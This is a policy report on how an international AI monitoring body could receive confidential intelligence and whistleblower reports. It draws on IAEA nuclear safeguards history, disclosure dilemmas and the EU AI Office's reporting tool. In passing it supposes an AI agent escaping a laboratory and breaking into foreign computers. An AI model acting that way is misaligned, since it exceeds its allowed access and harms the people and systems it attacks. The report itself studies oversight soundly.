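# Confidential and anonymous intelligence reporting to an international AI monitoring body

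## What a reporting channel would add to AI monitoring

Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit their development of AI, for example by capping the size of the training runs they allow or the number of advanced chips they keep outside inspected buildings. A state that accepts such limits will want to know whether the others keep them. The usual proposal is an international monitoring body that would collect declarations from each state and send inspectors to check them. No such body exists for AI. The nearest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses declarations, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that states do not turn nuclear material to weapons.

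Routine inspections cover only the sites a state has declared. If a government leaves a data centre off its list, the monitoring body has to learn about it some other way. Another member state's intelligence service may have a satellite image or an intercepted message, or someone with inside knowledge, such as an engineer or a supplier of cooling equipment, may decide to disclose it.

A report here is any information about a possible violation that a state or a person gives the monitoring body outside routine declarations and inspections. Its source is the person or thing the information originally came from. For example, a government may pass on a report whose source is a photograph, or an agent it will never name. An informant is a person who reports a suspected violation, whom many laws call a whistleblower.

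### What the nuclear record shows

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the history of nuclear inspections to see what an AI agreement could borrow. Inspections have a good record at declared sites. Inspectors count, weigh and sample nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive kinds. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a "significant quantity" (the IAEA's estimate of the amount needed for one weapon) from a facility under these safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had made plans to.

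States that wanted a nuclear weapon built secret facilities instead of using monitored ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did this while the standard safeguards agreement was in force, and the safeguards did not reveal the sites because negotiators had not designed the agreement to find them. After Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement that lets inspectors request access to almost any location in a country. But this right is of little use unless inspectors have some idea of where to go, and Baker concludes that the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for working that out.

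Baker counted four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. The exception was Iraq, where inspectors were working with extraordinary powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

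The individual cases are more complicated than the tally. Western services told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it, and the agency did not conclude until several years after the bombing that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. In North Korea, the agency's own first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, and American tips then pointed to the undeclared sites. Popular accounts credit an Iranian dissident group with revealing Iran's first two secret facilities, but some analysts argue that US intelligence had told the IAEA first, and Baker finds their argument convincing. Iran declared a third plant itself, reportedly because it had found out that Western services already knew about it.

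The nuclear cases show that reports have led inspectors to hidden sites that routine safeguards had missed. The experts Baker cites agree that national intelligence is indispensable for finding such sites, and Baker came across none who disagreed. But four states, three of them with tips, are too few to give a rate of any kind. The tally also leaves out secret facilities that nobody found, so it cannot show what share of hidden sites intelligence services catch. Almost none of the cases involved a state with an Additional Protocol in force, which leaves open how many sites inspectors with those wider powers would find unaided. Insiders hardly figure in the tally, unless one counts the disputed Iranian dissidents, so the nuclear record supports a reporting channel for intelligence services much better than one for individuals acting on conscience.

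Baker asks why an intelligence service that already knows about a secret plant would tell an international agency. Baker suggests that other governments have good reason to doubt a rival's secret evidence, whereas a finding by international inspectors can be credible enough to bring penalties. The state therefore gives the agency a lead it needs and gets independent confirmation in return.

The supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, so a monitoring body could track many chips from the factory onwards and might depend less on tips than the IAEA does. But uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Environmental samples revealed uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran. Baker sees no obvious equivalent to this sampling for AI. A hall that was cleared of forbidden chips last month may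 look like any other empty hall, so inspectors would rely much more on reports from people who helped clear it.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed design for a reporting channel comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The design has two versions. One is a draft treaty that MIRI put online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; the treaty's monitoring body is an agency called the ISIA. The other is a November 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to run the verification and special consideration for the two governments' own efforts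 to check on each other.

The paper's limits suggest what a violator would have to hide. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

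An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold but around four years to reach the banned level. A thousand, which would cost some $30 million at the same price, would reach the banned level in a little over three weeks. A worrying hidden project could therefore be much smaller than the giant data centres that are easy to spot by satellite, and once the chips are running there may be only weeks to report the run in time to stop it. The IAEA learned of Syria's reactor on a very different timescale. The better chance to catch a project is probably earlier, while somebody is still buying the chips and fitting out the building, when suppliers and contractors are well placed to notice.

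Scher and colleagues would locate chips by combining supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, state intelligence, open sources, monitoring of power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. For their restrictions on research, they rely on interviews and whistleblowers, because developing a better training algorithm requires no warehouse or unusual amount of power.

*Article X* of the online treaty covers reporting. An Information Consolidation division receives the reports and analyses them for the agency's Executive Council. The Council can then ask for more information, propose a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) or take no further action.

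The division would draw first on information from states. Each member must use its national technical means (its own remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception) to check that the others comply, and may not interfere with other members' means or deliberately conceal things from them. Although the draft treats members' intelligence as "a key source" of the agency's information, *Article X* does not require states to hand over what they find. It only requires the division to "be ready to receive this information". Sharing would therefore depend on goodwill, as it does under nuclear treaties, where Baker describes it as voluntary, informal and inconsistent.

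Individuals are the other key source. They may report concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification and false declarations. They may also report attempted or planned violations, and any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, even if it breaks no specific rule. The information must be credible and given in good faith. The draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information against retaliation. An informant can go to the agency or to a member state, and every member must run a domestic channel that connects to the agency's, though a domestic channel is of little help to someone whose own government is the violator.

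Most of this machinery would be needed even if MIRI's aims are mistaken. Baker's examples of possible agreements are far milder. Under one, developers would stop a large training run if the model's ability to mount cyberattacks reached a set level on an agreed benchmark. Under another, certain high-risk runs would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. A state could evade either rule by training at an undeclared site, and the monitoring body would again depend on someone reporting it. How much the body needs informants varies with the treaty's aims. It can rely on satellites and chip records if the treaty covers only very large clusters, but it depends more on informants as the threshold falls and the ban covers more research.

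### Confidential, anonymous, and reports about oneself

*Article X* asks for channels that are "secure, confidential, and, optionally anonymous". The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and keeps that identity secret, while anonymous reporting hides the sender's identity even from the recipient.

An engineer makes a confidential report if she gives the division her name and asks it never to tell anyone. If she sends the same documents through a system that gives the division no way to learn who she is, the report is anonymous. With a confidential report, staff can ask her follow-up questions and check that she worked where she claims, but someone could leak or steal her name from the agency's files. An anonymous report leaves no name to steal, although the documents may still reveal who she is, and staff have less evidence for judging whether to believe her.

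"Optionally" presumably means that the sender chooses, though the draft does not state this. The same phrase appears in the paragraph on intelligence from states, where it is harder to understand. It is unclear what the division would do with a satellite image from a government it could not identify.

Both kinds of report differ from an incident notification, in which a government tells others about a mishap of its own, such as one of its laboratories losing control of an AI agent that then broke into foreign computers. A government that sends such a notification wants the recipient to know who sent it and to believe that no attack was intended. A violation report concerns something that the responsible party is trying to hide, and its sender may have very good reasons to conceal their identity. A hotline between two capitals can therefore work for incident notifications and still be useless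 for violation reports.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The agreements governments have reached so far concern incidents. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was also unclear what notifications each side would give the other.

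The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. This uncertainty is a reason for the two countries to have a direct alert channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that they were still developing one in mid-November, and that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. Neither article describes a way for one country to report a suspected violation by the other, and there is not yet any agreement on limits that could be violated.

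Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this. A monitoring body could do little with such a commitment, since an informant would have no text to compare a suspicious programme with.

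On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, it would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the signatories eventually want to make public. They consider voluntary commitments by companies insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures. The letter partly supports this view, describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

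The scientists' body would be narrower than the one MIRI envisions, with no ban on superintelligence to enforce. It would still face a smaller version of the undeclared-site problem. A laboratory that has let a model escape may prefer not to register the escape, and if no outside victim notices, it will appear in the registry only if someone at the laboratory reports it.

The American government objects to international control in principle. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". VOA reported that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the November summit. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that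 he and Xi both want regulations.

Beijing's language was friendlier. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, as does everything the two governments announced in September or November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before the November summit, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own agreement does not yet exist.

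Positions of this kind have shifted before, though slowly. In the talks that led to the first US–Soviet arms limitation agreements in 1972, the Soviet Union refused inspections for fear of espionage. But under the INF Treaty of 1987, it let American monitors live beside one of its missile assembly plants.

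## How states hand over intelligence, and why they hold it back

An intelligence service that discovers a hidden data centre can tell the monitoring body, go public or keep quiet. Telling the body may bring inspectors to the site and persuade governments that would not act on the service's word alone. But it may also show the violator how the service found the data centre. A government that learns someone is reading its messages will change how it communicates, and if it identifies an agent, it may imprison or kill him.

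The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). It arises only when a state would gain something by exposing a violation and lose something by revealing what it knows. A state that discovers an ally cheating may see no gain in exposing it, so it stays silent without facing a dilemma. If the violator already knows about the satellite that photographed its plant, or can't afford to move the plant underground, the state loses little by publishing the picture.

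The losses can be serious. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the wars in Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves dug up and the evidence scattered. A government hiding AI chips could likewise move them after a photograph was published. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy won support at home and abroad by publishing pictures of Soviet missiles, but the CIA warned in a memo in March 1963 that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

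### The choice as an inequality

A state that weighs only these gains and losses will share a report when

V × p > S × q

Here V is what action against the violator is worth to the state, p is the chance that the monitoring body acts on the report, S is the value of the source, and q is the chance that sharing exposes the source.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that action against a hidden data centre is worth 100 to the state and that its agent there is worth 200, because he will be useful for years on other matters. If the state shares the full details, the body has a 30 per cent chance of acting. The state could instead remove the details that might identify the agent, which makes exposure less likely but gives the body less to act on.

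| Invented case | V × p | S × q | Does the state share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak confidentiality system, full details | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 200 × 0.25 = 50 | No |
| Weak confidentiality system, details removed | 100 × 0.10 = 10 | 200 × 0.08 = 16 | No |
| Strong confidentiality system, full details | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | Yes |

With these values, the state shares full details whenever the chance of exposure is below 15 per cent. But if the agent were worth 1,000, the expected loss would be 50 even under the strong system, more than the gain of 30, and the state would withhold the report. Good protection can therefore bring the body a lot of middling intelligence but still nothing from the best sources.

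V should count only what the state can't get more easily another way. A government that can bomb the site or privately pressure the violator gains less by reporting to the monitoring body.

The inequality also leaves out a motive for silence that has nothing to do with sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Governments that understand this danger publicise selectively. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop Pakistan, but the government kept the information to itself. Better information security at the IAEA might have helped if Washington was worried about its sources,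 but much less if it didn't want the violation known at all.

### From the service's files to the body's analyst

Suppose an intelligence service decides to share a photograph of AI chips in an undeclared hall, taken by an electrician it had recruited. The monitoring body's analyst will probably not receive the photograph in its original form.

The service first removes whatever might identify the electrician. It may crop and blur the picture and delete its timestamp. Hibbs (2012) writes in *Intel Inside* that governments degrade photographs this way before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. The analyst may no longer be able to count the racks or check the equipment against known models. Carnegie and Carson add that a recipient who can't see where a claim comes from may reasonably suspect manipulation, since the state making it usually has a stake in the outcome.

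Next, the service's staff write a version they can release. Intelligence officers call it a tear line, because it traditionally sat below a line where someone could tear the page and keep the secret part. The tear line for the photograph might be "A government has installed about 1,000 advanced chips at an undeclared site near its northern border." The analyst gets this conclusion without learning whether it rests on a photograph, an intercepted call or a rumor. If two services send similar tear lines, she can't tell whether both relied on the same source.

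The service also marks the text to show who may read it. American reports can carry a marking that bars all foreigners or one that lists the countries whose officials may see them. NATO and the Warsaw Pact also sorted access by nationality, according to Boatner's article *Sharing and Using Intelligence in International Organizations*, from about 1999. Boatner spent 30 years in American intelligence analysis and then two supporting the US mission to the United Nations. She doubts that nationality is a reliable guide in an international organisation, where some staff have fled their own governments and others feel closer to a country they weren't born in. Assigning jobs according to who may see what is also rarely practical. A marking may prevent the analyst from consulting the colleague who knows most about data-centre cooling because of his nationality.

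Originator control restricts her further. Under this rule, the body may not pass on or use intelligence without the consent of the service that supplied it. She may find a report convincing but be unable to cite it to the body's governing council or put it to the accused state. Prosecutors at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia partly got around this by using intelligence as lead evidence, to find other evidence that they could present in court. A monitoring body could likewise use the electrician's photograph to choose a building to inspect and then base its finding on what inspectors saw inside, but only if the chips were still there when they arrived.

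For the most sensitive material, the service may send no document. A briefing team might instead talk to one or two senior officials, or show them a picture and take it back. Boatner thinks information can sometimes pass orally to one or two people without being compromised. But the analyst then can't check the picture against later reports, and the organisation may lose the information if the officials who were briefed leave. States sometimes show material to a larger group. In 1993 the United States let the IAEA's whole Board of Governors see satellite images of North Korean sites.

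The analyst will want to know when the source took the photograph and how he got into the hall. She can ask a liaison officer, whom the supplying government appoints to deal with the body, but the officer may not know. The service may also refuse to say, because the answers would point to the electrician.

UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s (and that American intelligence exploited for its own spying), had this difficulty. It relied heavily on intelligence from the United States, Britain and Israel. Boatner reports that the providers wouldn't discuss their sources, and that confidence in their information fell when inspectors failed to find the materials they were seeking. Inspectors who found nothing had little means of telling whether the tip was wrong or the Iraqis had already moved the materials.

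All of these steps reduce the chance of exposure, but they also make the body less likely to act, as in the second row of the table. The electrician's photograph, for example, might end up as a single sentence read aloud to a director.

### What the IAEA may receive

Under Article VIII of the IAEA's founding statute, members should make available information that they judge helpful to the agency. Each member decides what to share, and the agency has no power to demand a particular satellite image or intercept.

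The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) uses the term "third-party information" for what a state, organisation or individual voluntarily gives the agency about another state. This may be evidence that a state has collected through its national means, or news that an exporter has turned down a suspicious order for nuclear equipment.

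The agency describes third-party information as "a very small part" of what it holds, which is surely true by volume. States with the main types of safeguards agreement send it around 700,000 accounting entries a year, while reports of refused nuclear purchases number about 150. But volume is a poor measure of influence, since a single satellite image can start an investigation that thousands of routine entries would never have prompted. In the same document, the agency acknowledges that third-party information can be important and says it has found some of it accurate and some of it lacking in credibility, but doesn't give the proportions.

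The IAEA's web page *Information collection and evaluation* repeats the phrase about a very small part. It mentions states and organisations as providers, but not individuals. An engineer wondering whether the agency would want to hear from her might get a different impression from each document.

### Does better protection bring in more intelligence?

If the inequality is roughly right, a body that protects intelligence better should receive more of it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested this on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analysed the full set of known nuclear proliferation cases. They conclude that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. They report the same result in *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of their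 book. Elsewhere in the book, they look for the same pattern in war crimes tribunals, trade disputes and foreign investment, using interviews and archives as well as statistics.

This is the best systematic evidence on the question, but many other things changed at the IAEA in the early 1990s.

In 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency set up a unit to analyse open sources and told its Board that it was using information member states had collected by national means. It began a voluntary scheme for reporting nuclear trade in 1993 and completed its first evaluation of a state as a whole in 1995. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, describes these changes as a strategic shift from routine accounting towards the proliferation risks in each country.

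These reforms raised p in the inequality. Before 1991, an intelligence service had little reason to brief an agency that mostly checked declared material. Once the agency was looking for hidden sites, a briefing was much more likely to produce results, and states would probably have shared more even if the agency had not improved how it protected secrets.

The dates also cast doubt on whether better protection caused the rise in sharing. The IAEA's Board approved its formal regime for protecting confidential safeguards information in 1997, but several member states had been briefing the agency about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Carnegie and Carson could reply that practice matters more than formal rules, because briefing a handful of officials requires little more than discretion and secure storage. That is plausible,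 but it makes it harder to say when protection improved, and so harder to attribute the rise in sharing to it.

American policy was also changing. Boatner recounts that President George H. W. Bush urged the UN in September 1992 to develop its intelligence capabilities, and that his national security strategy of January 1993 promised to share information with international organisations. The Clinton administration continued this policy. During these years Washington sent intelligence to UN peacekeepers, sanctions monitors and relief agencies, even though Boatner advised assuming that anything given to an international organisation could soon reach all its members. Much of this material was less sensitive than a tip about a secret reactor, and she was helping UN staff to protect it better. Still, if the United States was sharing more with the UN in general, some of the increase at the IAEA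 probably had the same cause.

The cause of the fall in suspected facilities is even less clear. South Africa gave up its bombs, Argentina and Brazil opened their programmes to each other's inspectors, and the end of the Cold War changed what many governments wanted from nuclear weapons. The number of suspected facilities also depends on the judgement of the people who suspect them. More tips would probably lengthen the list at first. A later decline might mean that states had given up cheating, or that they had become better at hiding it.

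The record of secret briefings is bound to be incomplete as well. Carnegie and Carson's *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma* lists papers from the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA, American archives and the Wilson Center. Recent briefings are less likely to have been declassified, so a count based on such papers may miss some. But the IAEA has been more open since 1991 about using member states' information, which would make sharing since then easier to spot. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

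American officials supported the Yugoslavia tribunal but for years resisted giving it classified evidence. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential information, they handed over intelligence that helped prosecutors indict top leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. This sequence fits the theory, but the United States also had an unusually strong motive to see Milošević charged, since NATO was bombing Yugoslavia when he was indicted in May 1999.

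Protection probably matters, since services would be foolish to ignore it and officials in several organisations describe it as a condition for sharing. How much it matters is much less certain. A better test would compare what one service gave to a body with strong protection and to a body without it, in the same year and on similar subjects.

### The reactor in Syria

Confidentiality cannot always overcome states' reluctance to share intelligence, as a case in Syria shows. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. The United States did not brief the agency until 24 April 2008, more than seven months later. American officials said that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help, and released photographs taken inside it.

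By then Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, criticised governments for withholding the information and Israel for bombing the site before his inspectors could examine it. The inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles of a kind Syria had not declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles and refused further visits. The agency did not issue its finding against Syria until May 2011. Its Board then referred Syria to the UN Security Council over the objections of Russia and China, and the Council took no action.

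A better confidentiality system would probably have made no difference. Israel had little reason to seek the IAEA's help because it could almost certainly destroy the building itself. A report to the agency would have led to a request for access, which would have told Syria that the reactor had been discovered. Syria could then have delayed inspectors while it finished the reactor or moved equipment away. American officials later said they had kept quiet after the raid because publicity might have provoked Syria to retaliate. Protecting the source seems to have been a secondary concern, and by April 2008 Washington was willing to publish the pictures.

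Because of the delay, other governments lost the chance to have the evidence checked. Inspectors would have found a building if they had reached the site in August 2007, but by the time they came in June 2008, they had to argue from particles and foreign photographs. Syria's friends on the Board could therefore vote against the finding without seeming unreasonable.

### The dispute over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

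Russia had other objections to the role of intelligence. The IAEA used the phrase "information-driven safeguards" for its practice of drawing on many kinds of data to search for undeclared activities. Russian diplomats began calling it "intelligence-driven". Hibbs explains that they worried bad information would provide a pretext for American interference in countries where Russia had allies and interests.

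Russia also had grievances. American intelligence about Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Fordo took it by surprise in 2009, and it disliked how the agency handled information that a former Soviet weapons scientist had worked in Iran. Russia protested loudly in 2011 when the director general, Yukiya Amano, drew partly on files from member states to suggest that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons.

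Iran took up the complaint and claimed to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries. Its ambassador told the Board that Western states wanted to turn safeguards into a way into the national security domain of developing countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) estimated that only perhaps a dozen states, led by Russia, were unwilling to endorse the agency's plans. But in September 2012 a larger group of members asked Amano to explain what he was trying to achieve.

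Hibbs thinks the agency had sound reasons for changing its methods, since states had shown that they were willing to cheat and unwilling to pay for many more inspections. He also thinks the critics had identified a real danger. In late 2012 the Associated Press published a document, attributed to Iran, with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Officials from a country that wanted to show that Iran's programme must be stopped had given it to the reporters. People in Vienna speculated that the leak was meant to sabotage negotiations. After talking to people likely to know, Hibbs concluded that the IAEA had probably already seen the document and argued internally about whether it was genuine.

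Originator control binds only the recipient, so a government can give the body a document in confidence and then leak it to a newspaper when it thinks the body is moving too slowly. The body can neither confirm nor deny that it has the document, and Amano was right not to do either.

The agency replied in full in its supplementary document of August 2014, after six technical meetings with member states. It stressed that most information came from the inspected states themselves and from its own work. Staff check the credibility of third-party information before acting on it, and their first step is always to raise the matter with the state in question. For each country, a group of specialists weighs all the evidence together, and its conclusions go through several layers of review. The agency also pointed out that its statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

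These are sensible precautions against false reports. The agency could also point to its record in 2003, when ElBaradei correctly rejected intelligence, backed by Washington, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

But the reply deals mainly with how the agency treats information after it arrives, and some of the unfairness occurs earlier. Suppose two states are cheating, and a powerful intelligence service dislikes one and is allied with the other. The service sends the agency accurate evidence about its enemy and nothing about its ally. The agency could check every document perfectly and still investigate only one of the cheats. Carnegie and Carson compare this power to a spigot that states can turn on and off to decide who comes under scrutiny, and they concede that a confidentiality system can't stop states from using it this way.

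Confidentiality may even make selective sharing easier, since outsiders can't see which governments are supplying the leads. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing is critical to effective verification, even though it creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the verification body. The body risks being seen as a tool of its best-informed members.

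### What happens when the common recipient closes

A state with a grievance may be able to do more than complain. In 2009 the UN Security Council created a panel of experts to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The panel grew to eight members, including one each from Russia and China. It gathered evidence from governments and its own investigations, and reported to the Council on smuggling, cyber theft and weapons work.

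By early 2024 the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, although the sanctions it had monitored remained in force.

In October 2024, eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

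For an intelligence service in one of these countries, the new team is in some ways a better recipient. Most of its members are American allies that already exchange secrets, so q is lower. They can also report on Russian arms purchases without having to show the report to a Russian expert or negotiate the wording with him.

The chance of action probably fell as well. The team has no UN mandate, and Russia and China can dismiss its findings as the opinion of eleven rivals. A shipping registry in a neutral country might well have answered a letter from a UN panel but feel free to ignore one from this group. Sharing intelligence among friendly states is safer, but those states mostly believed each other already. This arrangement largely removes Baker's reason for going to an international agency, which is that its findings can convince governments that distrust the accuser.

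The North Korea panel's mandate needed regular renewal by a council in which a country under investigation had a veto. An AI monitoring body with a permanent mandate would be harder to close, though its members could still withhold the money or intelligence it needs.

### When the best-informed states are the leading developers

The IAEA's main providers of intelligence have been nuclear-armed states reporting on countries that were trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement, by contrast, the United States and China would be both the leading sources and the leading suspects, so each would have a strong motive to report the other and none to report itself.

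Scher and colleagues build their agreement around this fact. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China as members, so an American report about a Chinese project would go to a council on which China held one of the two seats. If either country could block a decision, p would be close to zero for reports about the two states that matter most. The two countries would probably confront each other privately and use the common channel mainly for reports about everyone else.

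*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states with weak intelligence services could rely on verification by states with stronger ones. That might be adequate if the stronger states disagreed enough to report violations by each other's allies, but less so if the United States and China both decided to overlook a violation. The paper also advises against having an international agency do its own spying. States have spent decades building intelligence services that no agency could match, and it would expose them to new risks if they authorised an agency to spy.

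The sources would often be too valuable to risk. An intelligence service that has broken into a foreign AI laboratory's network can check whether the laboratory is keeping the agreement and can also copy its algorithms. Sharing a report would endanger both uses. Such access is like the agent worth 1,000 in the invented example, whose reports would be withheld even under the strong confidentiality system.

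The body's files would also be a target for state hackers. Carnegie and Carson interviewed an official who admitted that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to have access to some of its systems. The members shared information anyway, because most countries still couldn't see it. This is tolerable when the suspect is Syria, but under an AI agreement, the states best able to break into the body's computers would include the ones it most needed to investigate.

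AI reports would also contain a lot of commercial information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring, alongside human sources. Financial records can expose a company's customers, prices and plans. Carnegie and Carson treat company data as a separate kind of sensitive information, which governments withhold for fear of helping competitors. A report on a hidden data centre might combine an intercepted message with a chip maker's sales records, and both the intelligence service and the company would want a say in who saw it.

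States would have to hand over intelligence quickly, because a hidden training run could be over within weeks. Negotiating the wording and waiting for a liaison officer to answer an analyst's questions could easily take longer. To save time, the parties could agree in advance on standard wording, cleared staff and a deadline for answering questions. A duty to share would be harder to enforce, since nobody outside an intelligence service knows what it has withheld.

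The body could reduce its dependence on the two leading powers. The IAEA buys images from about 20 commercial satellite companies, and an AI agency could do the same, though satellite images reveal little about what the chips inside a building are doing. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, monitoring published research might catch people who break the rules openly. That would still leave covert projects to find. Other members could also share intelligence. Carnegie and Carson list Britain, France, Germany, India and Israel among the countries with strong intelligence services, and none of these leads in AI development. A French report about an American laboratory would come from outside the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but France would think hard before sending it. No intelligence service is likely to report a secret project run by its own government,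 so the body would have to hear about such a project from somebody who worked on it.

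## Reporting channels for AI insiders that already exist

An engineer who knows about a dangerous AI project has no international body to report it to, but if she works in Europe or certain American states, she can go to a regulator that has asked for such reports. These channels serve domestic laws, mostly about how companies build and sell AI, and were not designed to find hidden data centres. A monitoring body would still need to connect with them, since an insider will probably turn first to an authority she has heard of.

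### The European AI Office's tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the first channel of its kind in the world. The Initiative isn't a neutral judge, because it supports AI insiders and advised the Office on the tool's policies. An insider at a leading AI company had told the Initiative in a survey that staff needed a channel where they could be certain that "sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate".

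Anyone with a professional connection to an AI provider may use the tool. The Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. The Initiative interprets this to include suppliers. Users can report suspected breaches of the Act, as well as other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust.

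Suppose an engineer at a developer in Paris learns that it released a powerful model without assessing the risks, as the Act requires. Her report would go through these steps:

1. She opens the tool's website, describes what happened in any of the EU's official languages and attaches documents. She can leave out her name.
2. The tool gives her a secure inbox, where the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page promises that she can answer questions while remaining anonymous. If she has left no other contact details, the Office can reach her only there, so she has to keep logging in.
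3. Three members of staff receive the report, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. They need her consent before they share anything that identifies her with a third party.
4. The Office confirms within seven working days that it has the report. Within 14 working days it tells her whether the matter falls within its powers, and if not, it can refer the case to a national authority.
5. The Office investigates and tells her what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, sets out these deadlines.

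Despite its promise to ask for an informant's consent, the Office may reveal her identity without it when the law requires this for an investigation or a trial. This exception comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that protects people who report breaches of EU law. The Office has chosen to follow the Directive's confidentiality rules.

The Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

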